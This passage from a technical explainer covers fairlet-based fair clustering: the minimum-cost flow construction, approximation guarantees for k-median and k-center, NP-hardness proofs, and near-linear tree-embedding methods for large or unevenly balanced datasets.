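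Suppose the dataset has R red points and B blue points. Each blue point supplies one unit of flow, and each red point demands one. Every point also has t copies, which have no supply or demand. There are two more nodes, a reserve (β in the paper) that supplies R units and a drain (ρ) that demands B units. Total supply and total demand are therefore both R + B.

| Edge | Capacity | Cost per unit |
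| --- | --- | --- |
| reserve → each blue point | t − 1 | 0 |
| blue point → each of its copies | 1 | 0 |
| copy of a blue point → copy of a red point | 1 | distance between the two points |
| copy of a red point → that red point | 1 | 0 |
| red point → drain | t − 1 | 0 |
| reserve → drain (the bypass) | the smaller of R and B | 0 |

In the paper's list of edges, those between red points and their copies point the other way, but the flow in its proof runs in the direction given here, and the network works only with that direction.

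A blue point and a red point are linked when a unit passes from the blue point to the red one. A blue point has its own unit and can draw up to t − 1 more from the reserve, so it has between one and t links. A red point needs one unit and can pass up to t − 1 others to the drain, so it also has between one and t links. These capacities already limit the links, so the copies aren't strictly necessary. A single edge of capacity 1 from each blue point to each red point would give the same result with far fewer edges.

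Chierichetti and colleagues show case by case that any division into 1:t fairlets gives a valid flow. If a fairlet's hub is blue and has c red leaves, the hub draws c − 1 units from the reserve and sends one unit to each leaf. If the hub is red and has c blue leaves, each leaf sends its own unit to the hub, which keeps one and passes c − 1 to the drain.

If there are L links, B units come from the blues themselves and L − B from the reserve. The R + B − L units left in the reserve go along the bypass. The flow on the bypass equals the number of fairlets, because each fairlet is a star and a star has one link fewer than it has points. Every fairlet has at least one point of each colour, so the number of fairlets is at most the smaller of R and B, which is the capacity of the bypass.

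### Why the cheapest flow consists of stars

The network only requires each point to have between one and t links, so it also permits closed loops and chains with no hub, such as blue–red–blue–red. An optimal flow never contains either, and the proof is short.

If a connected group of points isn't a star, it has a link whose two ends, b and r, each have at least one other link. (If every link had an end with no other link, any point with several partners would be the hub of a star.) Deleting the link between b and r leaves both points with a partner, so each still meets its supply or demand. The unit that went from the reserve through b and r to the drain now takes the bypass, which adds nothing to the total. The total falls by d(b, r), so the original flow wasn't optimal.

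This argument assumes that d(b, r) is positive, as Chierichetti and colleagues do for simplicity. If a red and a blue point coincide, a minimum-cost flow might contain an unnecessary link of length zero, but deleting such links afterwards does no harm.

Each connected group is a star with at most t leaves, and the cost of the flow is the sum of the distances between hubs and their leaves. For k-center, the links only need to be no longer than a threshold τ. Chierichetti and colleagues give every link that meets this limit a cost of 1 and every longer link an infinite cost, and look for the smallest τ at which the flow has finite cost.

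Bercea and colleagues describe a simpler network for k-center. If blue is the more common colour, a source sends up to t units to each red, each red can send one unit to any blue within the threshold, and each blue passes one unit to a sink. If the flow reaches every blue, the reds are the hubs. This works when there are exactly t blues for every red, since every red must then take t of them. With fewer blues, the network doesn't force every red to take one. If t = 3 and there are two reds and three blues, one red might take all three blues and leave the other red with none. The 2017 network avoids this because every point has its own unit to send or receive.

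### The hub may not be the best centre

Suppose t = 2, with blue points at 0 and 10 and red points at 1, 2 and 9. Neither blue point can be grouped with all three reds, so the fairlets must be a triple and a pair.

| Fairlets | Cost with the blue point as hub |
| --- | --- |
| {0, 1, 2} and {9, 10} | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| {0, 1} and {2, 9, 10} | 1 + 8 + 1 = 10 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 9, 10} | 2 + 9 + 1 = 12 |

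The other three divisions, in which the red at 9 shares a fairlet with the blue at 0, cost even more, so the minimum-cost flow has cost 4. In this flow, the blue at 0 receives one unit from the reserve and sends one unit each to the reds at 1 and 2. The blue at 10 sends its own unit to the red at 9. The reserve's other two units go through the bypass, one for each fairlet.

These are the right fairlets, but the flow overstates their k-median cost as 4 because it measures every distance from the hub. The triple has a better centre at 1, one unit from each of its neighbours, so the true cost is 2 + 1 = 3.

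The triangle inequality limits how far off this can be. For a fairlet with hub h and leaves x₁ to xₛ, where s is at most t, and any other centre c, it gives Σᵢ d(h, xᵢ) ≤ s·d(h, c) + Σᵢ d(xᵢ, c).

The right-hand side is at most t times the fairlet's cost with centre c, which is d(h, c) + Σᵢ d(xᵢ, c). The distance from h to c counts once when c is the centre, but it can count once for every leaf when h is. The worst case reaches this factor of t when t red points share one location and their blue hub is one unit away, since the fairlet's cost is t with the hub as centre and 1 with a red point as centre.

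k-center uses the maximum distance instead of the sum. The distance from the hub to a leaf is at most d(h, c) + d(c, xᵢ), and neither term exceeds the fairlet's radius around c, so the factor is at most 2 however many leaves there are. In the example, the triple has a radius of 2 around its hub and 1 around the red point at 1, a factor of exactly 2. Both calculations also work if c lies outside the fairlet, so we can use them to compare the flow directly with the best fair clustering.

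It is tempting to run the flow and then move each centre to the best point of its fairlet. That fixes the example above, but it doesn't help in general, because the flow may have chosen the wrong fairlets. Suppose blues lie at two opposite corners of a unit square, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and two reds lie near each of the other corners:

- near (1, 0), at (0.9, 0) and (1, 0.1)
- near (0, 1), at (0, 0.9) and (0.1, 1)

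With t = 2, the flow assigns each blue the two reds that are 0.9 away from it, one from each corner, at a total cost of 3.6. Those two reds are far apart, so neither would be a better centre than the blue. If each blue were instead grouped with both reds from a single corner, the flow cost would rise to about 3.81. But with a red as its centre, each of these fairlets would cost only 0.9 + 0.14, for a total of about 2.08. Moving the reds closer to their corners brings the ratio between the 3.6 and 2.08 totals arbitrarily close to 2, which is again t.

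### What the 2017 algorithms guarantee

Each end-to-end ratio is the sum of the factor for the fairlets and the ratio of the colour-blind algorithm. For k-median, Chierichetti and colleagues used Li and Svensson's 2013 algorithm, which has a ratio of 1 + √3 + ε. Here ε can be any positive number, but smaller values mean longer running times.

That k-median ratio is now out of date. The best ratio had fallen to 2.613 by 2023, and *A (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithm for Metric k-Median* (Cohen-Addad, Grandoni and colleagues, 2025) reduced it to 2 + ε. Better results followed in October 2026. *A Better-than-2 Approximation for k-Median Part I* (Buhai, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) reached 1.95. *Iterative Randomized Rounding for k-Median in General and Euclidean Metrics* (Byrka, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reached 1.9999 with a different method, and 1.71955 for points in Euclidean space.

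An internal OpenAI model went further in the same month and proved a ratio of 1 + 2/e + ε, or about 1.74, for every metric. The result is part of the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the model's manuscripts. Buhai and colleagues note that this ratio is optimal, because Jain, Mahdian and Saberi showed in 2002 that doing better than 1 + 2/e is NP-hard. That hardness bound applies when the possible centres form a separate list. In the version that Chierichetti and colleagues study, the centres come from the points themselves, and the standard hardness bound is lower, 1 + 1/e or about 1.37, according to Byrka and colleagues. There may still be room for improvement in that version.

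| Problem | Factor for the fairlets | Ratio in 2017 | Ratio with the 2026 k-median result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k-center, perfectly balanced | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| k-center, 1:t | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| k-median, perfectly balanced | 1 | 2 + √3 + ε (about 3.73) | 2 + 2/e + ε (about 2.74) |
| k-median, 1:t | t | t + 1 + √3 + ε (about t + 2.73) | t + 1 + 2/e + ε (about t + 1.74) |

The k-center rows haven't changed because a ratio of 2 is already the best possible for colour-blind k-center unless P = NP, which hardly anyone believes. The ratio of 3 in the first row depends on the repaired edge weights.

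Both k-median rows add the two factors directly, but the sum may not hold for arbitrary representatives. The merging rule of Bercea and colleagues now gives a weaker but more reliable guarantee of 2t + 1 + 2/e + ε for 1:t fairlets.

Progress on k-median matters most when t is small. At t = 10, it lowers the guarantee only from 12.73 to 11.74, and most of what remains comes from the fairlets. The new algorithms are also far from practical. Byrka and colleagues' algorithm first opens a few too many centres, and Buhai and colleagues explain that removing c surplus centres by the standard method takes n^O(c/ε) time. Chierichetti and colleagues ran their tests with a local search of ratio 5, so by the same sum their program has a guarantee of 7 at t = 2, rather than the 4.73 of their theorem.

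### Why the best fairlets are hard to find

The flow problem can be solved exactly in polynomial time for every t, but it can't account for centres other than the hub. This limitation is hard to overcome, because Chierichetti and colleagues proved that finding an optimal 1:t fairlet decomposition for k-median is NP-hard for every fixed t of at least 3.

Their proof starts from a problem about graphs. Given a graph with n nodes, where t divides n, can we split the nodes into groups of t so that each group has one node adjacent to all the others in it? In other words, can we cover the graph with disjoint stars that each have t − 1 leaves? Kirkpatrick and Hell showed in 1978 that this is NP-hard for t of at least 3. The proof turns any such graph into a fairlet problem:

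1. Create one red point for every node, and n/t blue points.
2. Put two reds at distance 1 if their nodes are adjacent, and at distance 2 if they are not.
3. Put every blue at distance 2 from all other points.

These distances satisfy the triangle inequality because any detour has length at least 1 + 1 = 2, and no direct distance is greater than 2.

There are exactly t reds for every blue, and no fairlet may have more than t reds per blue, so every fairlet must have one blue and t reds. If one of those reds is adjacent to all the others, choosing it as the centre gives a cost of t + 1, because the other t − 1 reds are at distance 1 and the blue is at distance 2. If no red is adjacent to all the others, every red centre is at distance 2 from at least one other red, so the cost is at least t + 2. A blue centre gives a cost of 2t, which is no better.

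There are n/t fairlets, so the total cost is (t + 1)·n/t if the graph splits into stars, and at least one more if it doesn't. An algorithm that always found the cheapest fairlets would therefore determine whether the graph splits into stars.

For example, let t = 3 and suppose six nodes are in a row, each adjacent to the next. The first three and the last three each form a star, so the two fairlets cost 4 each, for a total of 8. Suppose instead that one node is adjacent to five others that have no edges among themselves. The group containing the central node still costs 4, but the other group has no edges, so its fairlet costs 6 and the total is 10.

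In these instances, minimizing the flow cost does not help find a good decomposition. Every hub is blue and lies at distance 2 from every red, so every decomposition has the same cost in the network, 2n. The only difficulty is deciding which reds to group together, and the network has no edges between reds.

The same construction proves that (t,1)-fair k-median is NP-hard when k = n/t, because each cluster must then be a single fairlet. Ordinary k-median is also NP-hard, but because of the need to choose k centres for the whole dataset. A fairlet decomposition does not depend on k, so the colour constraint is itself a source of hardness.

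The theorem leaves out t = 2 because the reduction doesn't prove hardness there. Each group has two nodes, and a star with one leaf is just an edge, so the question becomes whether the graph has a perfect matching. Edmonds found a polynomial-time algorithm for that in 1965, and it works on all graphs, not only bipartite ones. For larger t, the theorem rules out only an efficient exact algorithm (if P ≠ NP). The two kinds of graph may differ by a single unit of total cost, so the proof doesn't exclude an efficient algorithm that always comes within, say, 1% of the optimum.

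### The running time

Finding fairlets can take too long on large datasets, even with polynomial-time algorithms. An evenly split dataset of n points has n²/4 red-blue pairs, and the matching algorithm needs the distance for each of them. For ten thousand applicants, that is 25 million distances. The algorithm then runs for n/2 rounds, and each round may have to check every pair, so the total time grows with the cube of n. The flow network is larger because each red-blue pair has t² edges between its copies. With t = 2, the network for the same applicants has 100 million of these edges.

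Faster algorithms exist for both problems, including a 2022 minimum-cost flow method whose running time is almost proportional to the number of edges, but that number is quadratic in n. Keeping only the short edges can fail because some points have no partner nearby. On the line above, every perfect matching includes at least one pair ten or more units apart.

Backurs and colleagues say the fairlet step takes super-quadratic time and dominates the method's running time. Chierichetti and colleagues tested the method on samples of 600 and 1,000 records. Backurs and colleagues wanted to cluster datasets including one with 2,458,285 records, which would have about 1.5 trillion red-blue pairs if the colours were evenly split. Storing the distance for each pair in four bytes would take six terabytes.

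### A ratio of 9 to 10

A second limitation is that 1:t fairlets can guarantee only balances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, while many datasets have balances in between. Backurs and colleagues give the example of colours in the ratio 9:10.

Suppose the bank has 900 red and 1,000 blue applicants. Pairing them would leave 100 blues without a partner, so the next option is t = 2, which might produce 800 pairs and 100 triples with one red and two blues each. If those triples lie in the same part of the space, the merge step may put them all into one cluster of 100 reds and 200 blues. That cluster has a balance of 0.5, while the full set of applicants has a balance of 0.9. A bank that wants every cluster's balance above 0.8, in line with the 80 percent rule, can't get that guarantee from 1:t fairlets unless it has equal numbers of red and blue applicants.

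The bank could drop 100 blues at random and pair the rest, but it would still have to assign those 100 people to clusters. If each of them joins the cluster with the nearest centre, the guarantee no longer holds. Backurs and colleagues also object that dropping points ignores part of the data, and that a slightly looser ratio could allow a much better clustering.

The natural solution is to build fairlets for the ratio 9:10 itself, with up to nineteen points in each. But a group of nine reds and ten blues has no single point that can act as a hub and collect the rest. Bercea and colleagues give this as the reason their flow method fails for such ratios.

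## How can fairlets be built for millions of points?

Backurs and colleagues dealt with both limitations in 2019 by replacing the real distances between points with distances along a tree. Their method builds fairlets for any whole numbers r and b, including 10 and 9, in time almost proportional to the number of points. But its approximation ratio is worse, and grows slowly with the size of the dataset.

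The tree comes from a nested grid, in which large cells contain smaller ones. The tree distance between two points depends only on the smallest cell that contains both, so from any point outside a cell, all the points inside it are equally far away. The algorithm can therefore use the number of red and blue points in each cell instead of computing the distance between every red-blue pair, the step that made earlier methods slow.

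### From a grid to a tree

Backurs and colleagues first put a box around the data, twice as wide as the data in every direction, and shift it by a random amount that still leaves every point inside. The box is the first cell. They then repeat three steps:

1. Cut each side of the cell into γ equal parts. In d dimensions, this gives γ^d smaller cells.
2. Discard the empty cells.
3. Cut up each remaining cell in the same way, unless it holds a single point or has reached a fixed minimum size.

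Each cell becomes a node of the tree, with an edge to each cell directly inside it. Each edge's length is proportional to the diagonal of the larger cell, so edges get shorter by a factor of γ at each level down. A tree with this property is a hierarchically well-separated tree, or γ-HST.

Discarding empty cells keeps the tree small. In 25 dimensions, halving every side of a cell gives 2²⁵ smaller cells, or about 33.5 million, but n points can't occupy more than n of them.

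The path between two points in the tree runs up to the smallest cell that contains both and then down. If each edge is at least half as long as the diagonal of the larger cell, this path is never shorter than the straight line between the points. But it can be much longer, because a grid line near the top of the tree may separate two points that are close together.

Suppose the bank's applicants differ only in income, measured in thousands of dollars, their incomes span 32, and γ = 2. The box is then 64 wide. Let the edges below a cell of width w have length w/2, and let the smallest cells be 1 wide. For two applicants whose incomes differ by 1, the tree distance depends on where the random shift puts the grid lines.

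| Width of the smallest shared cell | Chance | Tree distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 6 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 14 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 30 |
| 32 | 1/32 | 62 |
| 64 | 1/32 | 126 |

The applicants are only one unit apart, but their average distance in the tree is 12. In one case out of 32, the first cut separates them and the path between them is 126 units long. Without the random shift, the first cut would separate some pairs every time. For example, if it always fell at $40,000, applicants earning $39,900 and $40,100 would always be as far apart as the tree allows.

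The distortion of a random tree is the largest factor by which the average tree distance between two points exceeds their real distance. In the example, it grows with the number of levels. The wider a cell is, the less likely it is to be the smallest one that two neighbours share, but the path through it is longer in about the same proportion, so each level adds about the same amount to their average tree distance. Doubling the range of incomes adds one level and raises this average from 12 to 14.

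The same reasoning works in d dimensions. If two points are a distance δ apart, the chance that a grid with cells of side w separates them is at most √d·δ/w, because a grid line may fall between them in any of the d directions. The path then has a length of order γ·√d·w. Multiplying the two gives γ·d·δ, whatever the value of w. Backurs and colleagues assume that the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance in the data is at most some power of n, so there are O(log_γ n) levels and the distortion is O(γ·d·log_γ n). (The O means "up to a constant factor".)

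A bound on the average distortion is enough for k-median because the cost is a sum of distances. The best fairlet decomposition doesn't depend on the random shift of the grid, so its expected cost in the tree is at most the distortion times its real cost. If an algorithm finds a decomposition whose cost in the tree is within a factor c of the best possible, its expected real cost is at most c times the distortion times the optimal cost. The remaining problem is to find good fairlets in a tree.

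### Heavy points

Take a node v and a fairlet whose points lie under different children of v. Backurs and colleagues call these points heavy with respect to v. Every point is heavy with respect to exactly one node, the lowest one that has the point's whole fairlet beneath it. (Fairlets that lie entirely within one of the smallest cells are an exception, but their cost is negligible.)

Let h(v) be the distance from v down to the points below it. If every point pays for the path up to the node where it is heavy, the cost of a decomposition is

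Σᵥ (number of heavy points at v) × h(v)

Since h(v) shrinks by a factor of about γ at each level, heavy points near the top of the tree add by far the most to the objective. The algorithm therefore starts at the top, where it keeps the number of heavy points as low as it can.

This formula measures distances from the node v, while the k-median cost measures them from one of the fairlet's own points. Whichever point is the centre, at least one other point of the fairlet lies under a different child of v, at a distance of 2h(v). Since the fairlet has at most r + b points, the formula overstates the cost in the tree by a factor of at most r + b. Backurs and colleagues also claim that it never understates this cost, which isn't quite right. Three points under three different children cost 3h(v) by the formula, but 4h(v) from the best of the three. The true cost is always less than twice the formula's,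 so the error only changes a constant.

At each node, the task is to remove points from the children so that

- the points left in each child have balance at least b/r,
- the removed points, taken together, also have balance at least b/r, and
- the number of removed points is as small as possible.

The removed points are the heavy ones. Because of the second condition, the algorithm can immediately divide them into fairlets in any way that meets the ratio. It can then repeat the process in every child, down to the smallest cells, because of the first condition.

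### The three stages

Backurs and colleagues solve this problem approximately, using only the counts of reds and blues in each child.

1. Remove the surplus. If a child has R reds and B blues, with R at least as large as B, it can keep at most rB/b reds. The other R − ⌊rB/b⌋ have to leave, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The same rule applies with the colours exchanged. If the removed points now meet the ratio, stop.
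2. Borrow free points. Otherwise one colour, say red, is too common among the removed points. Take blues from children that can lose them and still meet the ratio. Stop when the removed points meet the ratio or when no child has a blue to spare.
3. Add unsaturated fairlets. If there are still too many reds, divide each child into saturated fairlets, which have exactly r reds and b blues, and at most one smaller, unsaturated fairlet. Remove unsaturated fairlets until the removed points meet the ratio.

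Suppose the bank wants (2,1)-fair clusters and a node has two children. One child has five red points and one blue, and the other has one red and three blue.

| | First child | Second child | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 5 red, 1 blue | 1 red, 3 blue | none |
| After stage one | 2 red, 1 blue | 1 red, 2 blue | 3 red, 1 blue |
| After stage two | 2 red, 1 blue | 1 red, 1 blue | 3 red, 2 blue |

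The first child has only one blue, which can be grouped with at most two reds, so three reds must be removed. The second child has only one red, which can be grouped with at most two blues, so one blue must be removed. These four points, three reds and one blue, have a balance of 1/3, which is too low, so another blue is needed. It comes from the second child, which has two blues left, because removing the first child's only blue would leave its reds unbalanced. The five removed points then form two fairlets, one with two reds and a blue and one with a red and a blue, so stage three isn't necessary. No solution has fewer than five heavy points, because stage one's four removals were unavoidable and those four points don't meet the ratio on their own.

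Stage three is necessary if one child has three reds and one blue and the other has one red and one blue. Stage one removes a single red from the first child. Neither child can then lose a blue and stay balanced. The second child consists of one unsaturated fairlet, so the algorithm removes both of its points to form a triple with the first red. This solution is the best possible, although it has three heavy points and stage one removed only one.

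In general, stage three can remove more points than necessary. An unsaturated fairlet with rᵢ reds and bᵢ blues satisfies b·rᵢ < r·bᵢ, and since both sides are whole numbers, they differ by at least 1. One extra red among the removed points adds b to the left side, so b unsaturated fairlets are enough to compensate for it. Each of these has fewer than r + b points, so stage three removes at most about b(r + b) points for every point that had to be removed in stage one. If the children don't have that many unsaturated fairlets, the algorithm removes all of them. The remaining points then have exactly b blues for every r reds, and since the node as a whole meets the ratio, the removed points must meet it too.

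The paper's text describes stage two correctly, but its pseudocode has two mistakes. It takes the larger of the number of blues needed and the number available, when it should take the smaller. Its formula for the number available is also wrong, because it gives the number of blues that have to stay instead of the number that can leave. For a child with two reds and four blues, the formula gives one, but three blues can leave.

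### Perfect balance on the line

If every cluster must be perfectly balanced, stage one is always enough, because the node has as many reds as blues and so its children have as many surplus reds in total as surplus blues.

In the earlier example, the reds are at 0, 1, 2 and 10, the blues are at 3, 11, 12 and 13, and the best pairing has a total distance of 26. If the first cut falls between 3 and 10, the left half has three reds and one blue, and the right half has one red and three blues. The algorithm removes two reds from the left and two blues from the right and pairs them. The total distance is 26 whichever reds and blues it picks and however it pairs them.

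If the first cut falls between 2 and 3, the left half has three reds and the right half has one red and four blues. The three reds on the left have to pair with three of the blues across the cut. If the blue at 3 is not one of those three, it has to pair with the red at 10, and the total rises to 40. The blue at 3 is only one unit from the red at 2, but the first cut separates them.

### The guarantee and where its factors come from

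Backurs and colleagues prove that the expected cost of the fairlets is within a factor of O(d·(r⁸ + b⁸)·log n) of the best decomposition's cost, and that the algorithm takes O(d·n·log n) time. The algorithm processes each node twice, once as a child and once as a parent, and does a fixed amount of arithmetic each time.

| Source of the loss | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| The three stages may produce too many heavy points | r² + b² |
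| The algorithm measures distances from a node, not from a centre | r + b |
| The tree distorts distances | (r⁵ + b⁵)·d·log n |

The factor r⁵ + b⁵ appears because the proof sets γ to about that size. γ has to be so large because the algorithm doesn't choose carefully which points to remove. Suppose the ratio is 1:1 and a child has three reds and two blues, so one red has to be removed. One cell in the child has two reds, and another has one red and two blues. Removing a red from the first cell leaves two heavy points at the next level. Removing it from the second leaves four, because one cell then has two reds and the other has two blues.

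Removing a point may break up a good fairlet of up to r + b points further down, and repairing the damage adds at most about (r² + b²)h to the cost for each of those points, where h is the height of the child. The algorithm may also remove r² + b² times as many points as necessary. The product of these three factors has degree five in r and b. The damage occurs at least one level lower, where paths are γ times shorter, so if γ is large enough, it adds no more than a fixed fraction to the cost.

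The factor r⁸ + b⁸ is 257 for (2,1) and about 143 million for (10,9), and the bound multiplies it by d·log n. Numbers this large don't help predict the cost on any real dataset. The bound's slow growth with n is more informative. For a fixed ratio and number of dimensions, the bound only doubles when n goes from a thousand to a million.

The proof doesn't cover the authors' own program, because the program uses a 2-HST, which halves each side of a cell. This is simpler and distorts distances less, but damage at lower levels no longer shrinks fast enough for the argument to work. The program divided 2,458,285 census records into fairlets in just under six minutes. Mantuano and colleagues still used it as a benchmark for large datasets in 2026. Their fastest method, which doesn't use fairlets, took 99.70% less time on nearly 2.5 million points.

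The random shift of the grid affects only the cost. Every fairlet meets the required ratio wherever the grid lines fall, so the bank can try several random shifts and keep the decomposition with the lowest cost. Each try has at least a 50% chance of producing a decomposition with at most twice the expected cost, so the chance that ten tries all exceed that limit is less than one in a thousand.

The bank still has to merge the fairlets. As before, this adds (r + b)β to the approximation ratio, where β is the approximation ratio of the colour-blind k-median algorithm. It also adds that algorithm's running time, so the whole method is near-linear only if the colour-blind algorithm is too.

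The tree method is faster than matching and flow and lets r and b be chosen freely, but it lacks their constant approximation ratio. Backurs and colleagues left it as an open problem to find an algorithm with both a constant ratio and a near-linear running time.

### Better trees

Part of the loss comes from the grid, not from trees in general. A standard random projection can first reduce the number of dimensions to O(log n) while changing distances by only a constant factor, so d in the bound need not exceed about log n. Böhm and colleagues note that a further reduction to O(log k) may be possible.

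Goranci, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Embedding in High Dimensions*, remove d from the distortion. Their trees for Euclidean space have a distortion of O(log n), the best that trees can achieve in general. They give each point a random number between 0 and 1. At every scale, a point takes its label from the lowest number in its neighbourhood, and points with the same label go into the same part. The chance of separating two neighbours then depends on how many points are nearby, whereas with a grid it grows with the number of dimensions.

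The three stages should also work on such a tree. Skipping levels turns a tree whose edges halve at each level into a steeper one, and increases distances by a factor of at most γ. For fixed r and b, this would reduce the approximation ratio for the fairlets from O(d·log n) to O(log n). A better tree alone couldn't make the ratio constant.

### Constant ratios in special cases

When clusters must be perfectly balanced and the points have only a few dimensions, fairlets can be built in near-linear time with a constant approximation ratio. The problem is then to find the perfect matching between red and blue points with the smallest total Euclidean distance, which researchers in computational geometry have studied for other reasons. *A deterministic near-linear time approximation scheme for geometric transportation* (Fox and Lu, 2022) gives an algorithm that finds a matching whose total distance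 is at most 1 + ε times the minimum, in time O(n·ε^−(d+2)·log⁵ n·log log n) for any fixed dimension d.

Fox and Lu also start from nested cells, but they add direct connections between nearby cells of the same size. Two close neighbours on opposite sides of a grid line no longer have to be connected through a distant common ancestor, as the points at 2 and 3 were in the line example. These connections turn the tree into a network, so counting surpluses is no longer enough. Fox and Lu instead solve a flow problem approximately, which takes near-linear time because the network is sparse.

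According to Fox and Lu, Raghvendra and Agarwal had a randomised near-linear method for the matching problem about a decade earlier, so the question was already answered for this special case when Backurs and colleagues posed it.

The transportation algorithm also works for datasets with exactly t reds for every blue when the bank requires a balance of 1/t. Each blue is a hub with a demand of t units. The optimal transport gives the same fairlets as the flow method, and the factor of t is multiplied by 1 + ε.

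The weakness of this approach is that the factor ε^−(d+2) grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, d. With ε = 1/2 and the 25 attributes that Backurs and colleagues used for their largest dataset, it is 2²⁷, or about 134 million. The approach also can't handle ratios such as 9:10, because their fairlets have no hub.

Another special case is a small number of clusters, k. *On Coresets for Fair Clustering in Metric and Euclidean Spaces* (Bandyapadhyay, Fomin and Simonov, 2020) uses coresets to get within a factor of 1 + ε of the best fair clustering in Euclidean space, for any bounds on the groups' shares. The running time is near-linear in n and linear in d, but exponential in k. For two groups, it includes a factor of (2k)^O(k), which is about 10⁶⁴ for 20 clusters even if the exponent is only 2k. So the method solves the open problem in theory when k is a small constant, without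 building fairlets.

### A tree on the centres

The factor of log n comes from putting all n points in the tree. Vakilian, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, avoids this in *Tight Approximations for Pairwise Fair Clustering via Scalar Repair on Tree Embeddings* (2026) by choosing the centres first. The method runs a colour-blind k-median algorithm, assigns every point to its nearest centre, and builds an HST on the centres alone. It then decides how many points of each colour to move between centres so that every cluster meets the ratio, and finds the assignment matching those numbers that has the smallest total distance from points to centres.

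There are at most k centres, so the expected cost is within O(log k) of the best fair clustering, and this ratio doesn't depend on r, b or d. With 20 clusters and the 2.5 million census records, log₂ k is about 4.3 and log₂ n is about 21. The guarantee is stronger than the tree method's, but the algorithm is slower because deciding how many points to move takes time at least quadratic in n. The approach builds on *Fair Representation Clustering with Several Protected Classes* (Dai, Makarychev and Vakilian, 2022), which also puts the centres in a tree but takes time exponential in the number of groups.

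Vakilian also explains why log k may be hard to beat. In capacitated k-median, each centre can serve only a limited number of points. For decades, the best known ratio for that problem has been O(log k) when neither the capacities nor the number of centres may be exceeded. Even a fair k-median algorithm that handled only two groups would lead to a better algorithm for capacitated k-median if its ratio grew more slowly than log k, whatever the required balance.

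The answer to the 2019 question therefore depends on whether a constant approximation ratio may vary with r and b. If it may not, the problem is open even for polynomial-time algorithms. If it may, the methods above achieve a constant ratio in near-linear time for 1:1 and exact 1:t datasets in a fixed number of dimensions, and also for a fixed number of clusters. None of them does so for a 9:10 dataset with many clusters.

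### When the data keep changing

A bank receives new applications every day, and rebuilding all the fairlets each time would be wasteful. Goranci and colleagues show how to update their trees as points arrive and leave. The trees can be used to maintain a matching between two sets of equal size, with a total distance that is within an expected factor of O(log n) of the minimum. Adding or deleting a pair of points takes about n^ε time, where ε can be any fixed number between 0 and 1, although smaller values increase the constant in the O(log n) factor. If the two sets are the reds and the blues, this matching is a perfectly balanced fairlet decomposition. Each update must add or remove one point of each colour, so the result doesn't cover an applicant pool that gains two women and no men.

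They also build the tree on many machines at once, in a constant number of communication rounds. This gives an O(log n) approximation of the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest possible total distance when pairing red points with blue points.

Most other work on streams and distributed data concerns fair k-center, not fairlets. According to *Creating Robust and Fair Graph Structures for Connectivity and Clustering* (2026), the first scalable algorithms for distributed and streaming data appeared in 2022. One runs on many machines in a constant number of rounds, another makes two sequential passes over the data, and both have constant approximation ratios. *Fair Clustering in the Sliding Window Model* (2025) covers the case where only the most recent points count, for instance because a company must delete old records.

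An algorithm in *Moderate Dimension Reduction for k-Center Clustering* (2023) handles both insertions and deletions for fair k-center. It returns an estimate of the cost and a set of centres, so the bank would still have to solve a fair assignment problem to group the applicants.

### Why k-center is slower

The tree method doesn't work as well for k-center. In the income example, two close neighbours have only a 1 in 32 chance of landing on opposite sides of the first cut. But if many such pairs are spread along the whole range, the first cut almost certainly separates at least one pair. This adds one long distance to the thousands in the k-median sum, but the k-center objective is the largest distance, so a single separated pair can determine its value.

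Arutyunova and colleagues still compute 1:t fairlets for k-center with a flow algorithm. Apart from a logarithmic factor, its running time for n points is n^(2+o(1))/t, which is roughly quadratic in n for a fixed t. Böhm and colleagues give part of a faster method for equally large groups. Gonzalez's greedy method for ordinary k-center finds k centres in O(n·d·k) time, and some fair clustering with those centres has a radius at most three times the optimum. Finding that clustering takes a further flow computation for two colours and is much harder for three or more.

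## What happens with more than two groups, or when the ratio does not divide evenly?

An (r,b)-fair clustering usually lets colour ratios vary somewhat between clusters. A stricter rule requires every cluster to have the same colour proportions as the whole dataset, so adding a single point can make it impossible to form more than one cluster.

Bercea and colleagues give the example of 49 red and 51 blue points. A subset with R reds and B blues has the same proportions only if 51·R = 49·B. Since 49 and 51 have no common factor, R must be a multiple of 49, so the only such subset is the whole set. If there were 50 points of each colour instead, they could form 50 red-blue pairs.

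The number of fairlets under this rule is the greatest common divisor of the colour counts. The bank's 900 red and 1,000 blue applicants form 100 fairlets of nine reds and ten blues each. If one more red applicant arrives, 901 and 1,000 have no common factor, and everyone has to go into one cluster. More colours make this outcome more likely, because the divisor has to divide every count. Two large numbers picked at random have no common factor about 61% of the time, while five have no factor common to all of them about 96% of the time.

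### Exact shares, intervals and pairwise limits

The strict rule is called exact ratio preservation. For every cluster C and every colour i, with Pᵢ for the points of colour i in the dataset P, it requires

|C ∩ Pᵢ| / |C| = |Pᵢ| / |P|

Interval constraints let colour i's share of each cluster vary between a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ. Setting both bounds to the colour's share of the dataset requires every cluster to match that share exactly. With two colours, (r,b)-fairness is the case where both colours' shares must lie between b/(r + b) and r/(r + b).

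Bandyapadhyay, Chlamtáč and colleagues (2024), in *A Polynomial-Time Approximation for Pairwise Fair k-Median Clustering*, study a third rule, which calls a cluster pairwise fair if no colour has more than t times as many points in it as any other colour. This is the same as (t,1)-fairness when there are two colours, but with three it differs from an interval rule, which limits each colour's share of the cluster. In one of their examples, a cluster of four red points, one blue and one green meets limits of 1/3 to 2/3 for red and 1/6 to 1/3 for each of the others, but it is not pairwise fair for t = 2 because it has four times as many red points as blue.

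Merging fairlets is safe under all three rules, because each consists of linear inequalities without a constant term.

Intervals avoid the divisibility problem only if they are wide enough. Suppose there are 50 reds and 49 blues, so reds make up 50.51% of the dataset, and the bank limits them to 49/97, or 50.52%, of any cluster. There is one more red than blue, so some cluster must have more reds than blues. With one extra red, that cluster needs at least 48 blues to stay within the limit. That leaves at most one red and one blue, so the bank can form at most two clusters, and the second would be a single pair.

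### Why intervals make fairlets hard to find

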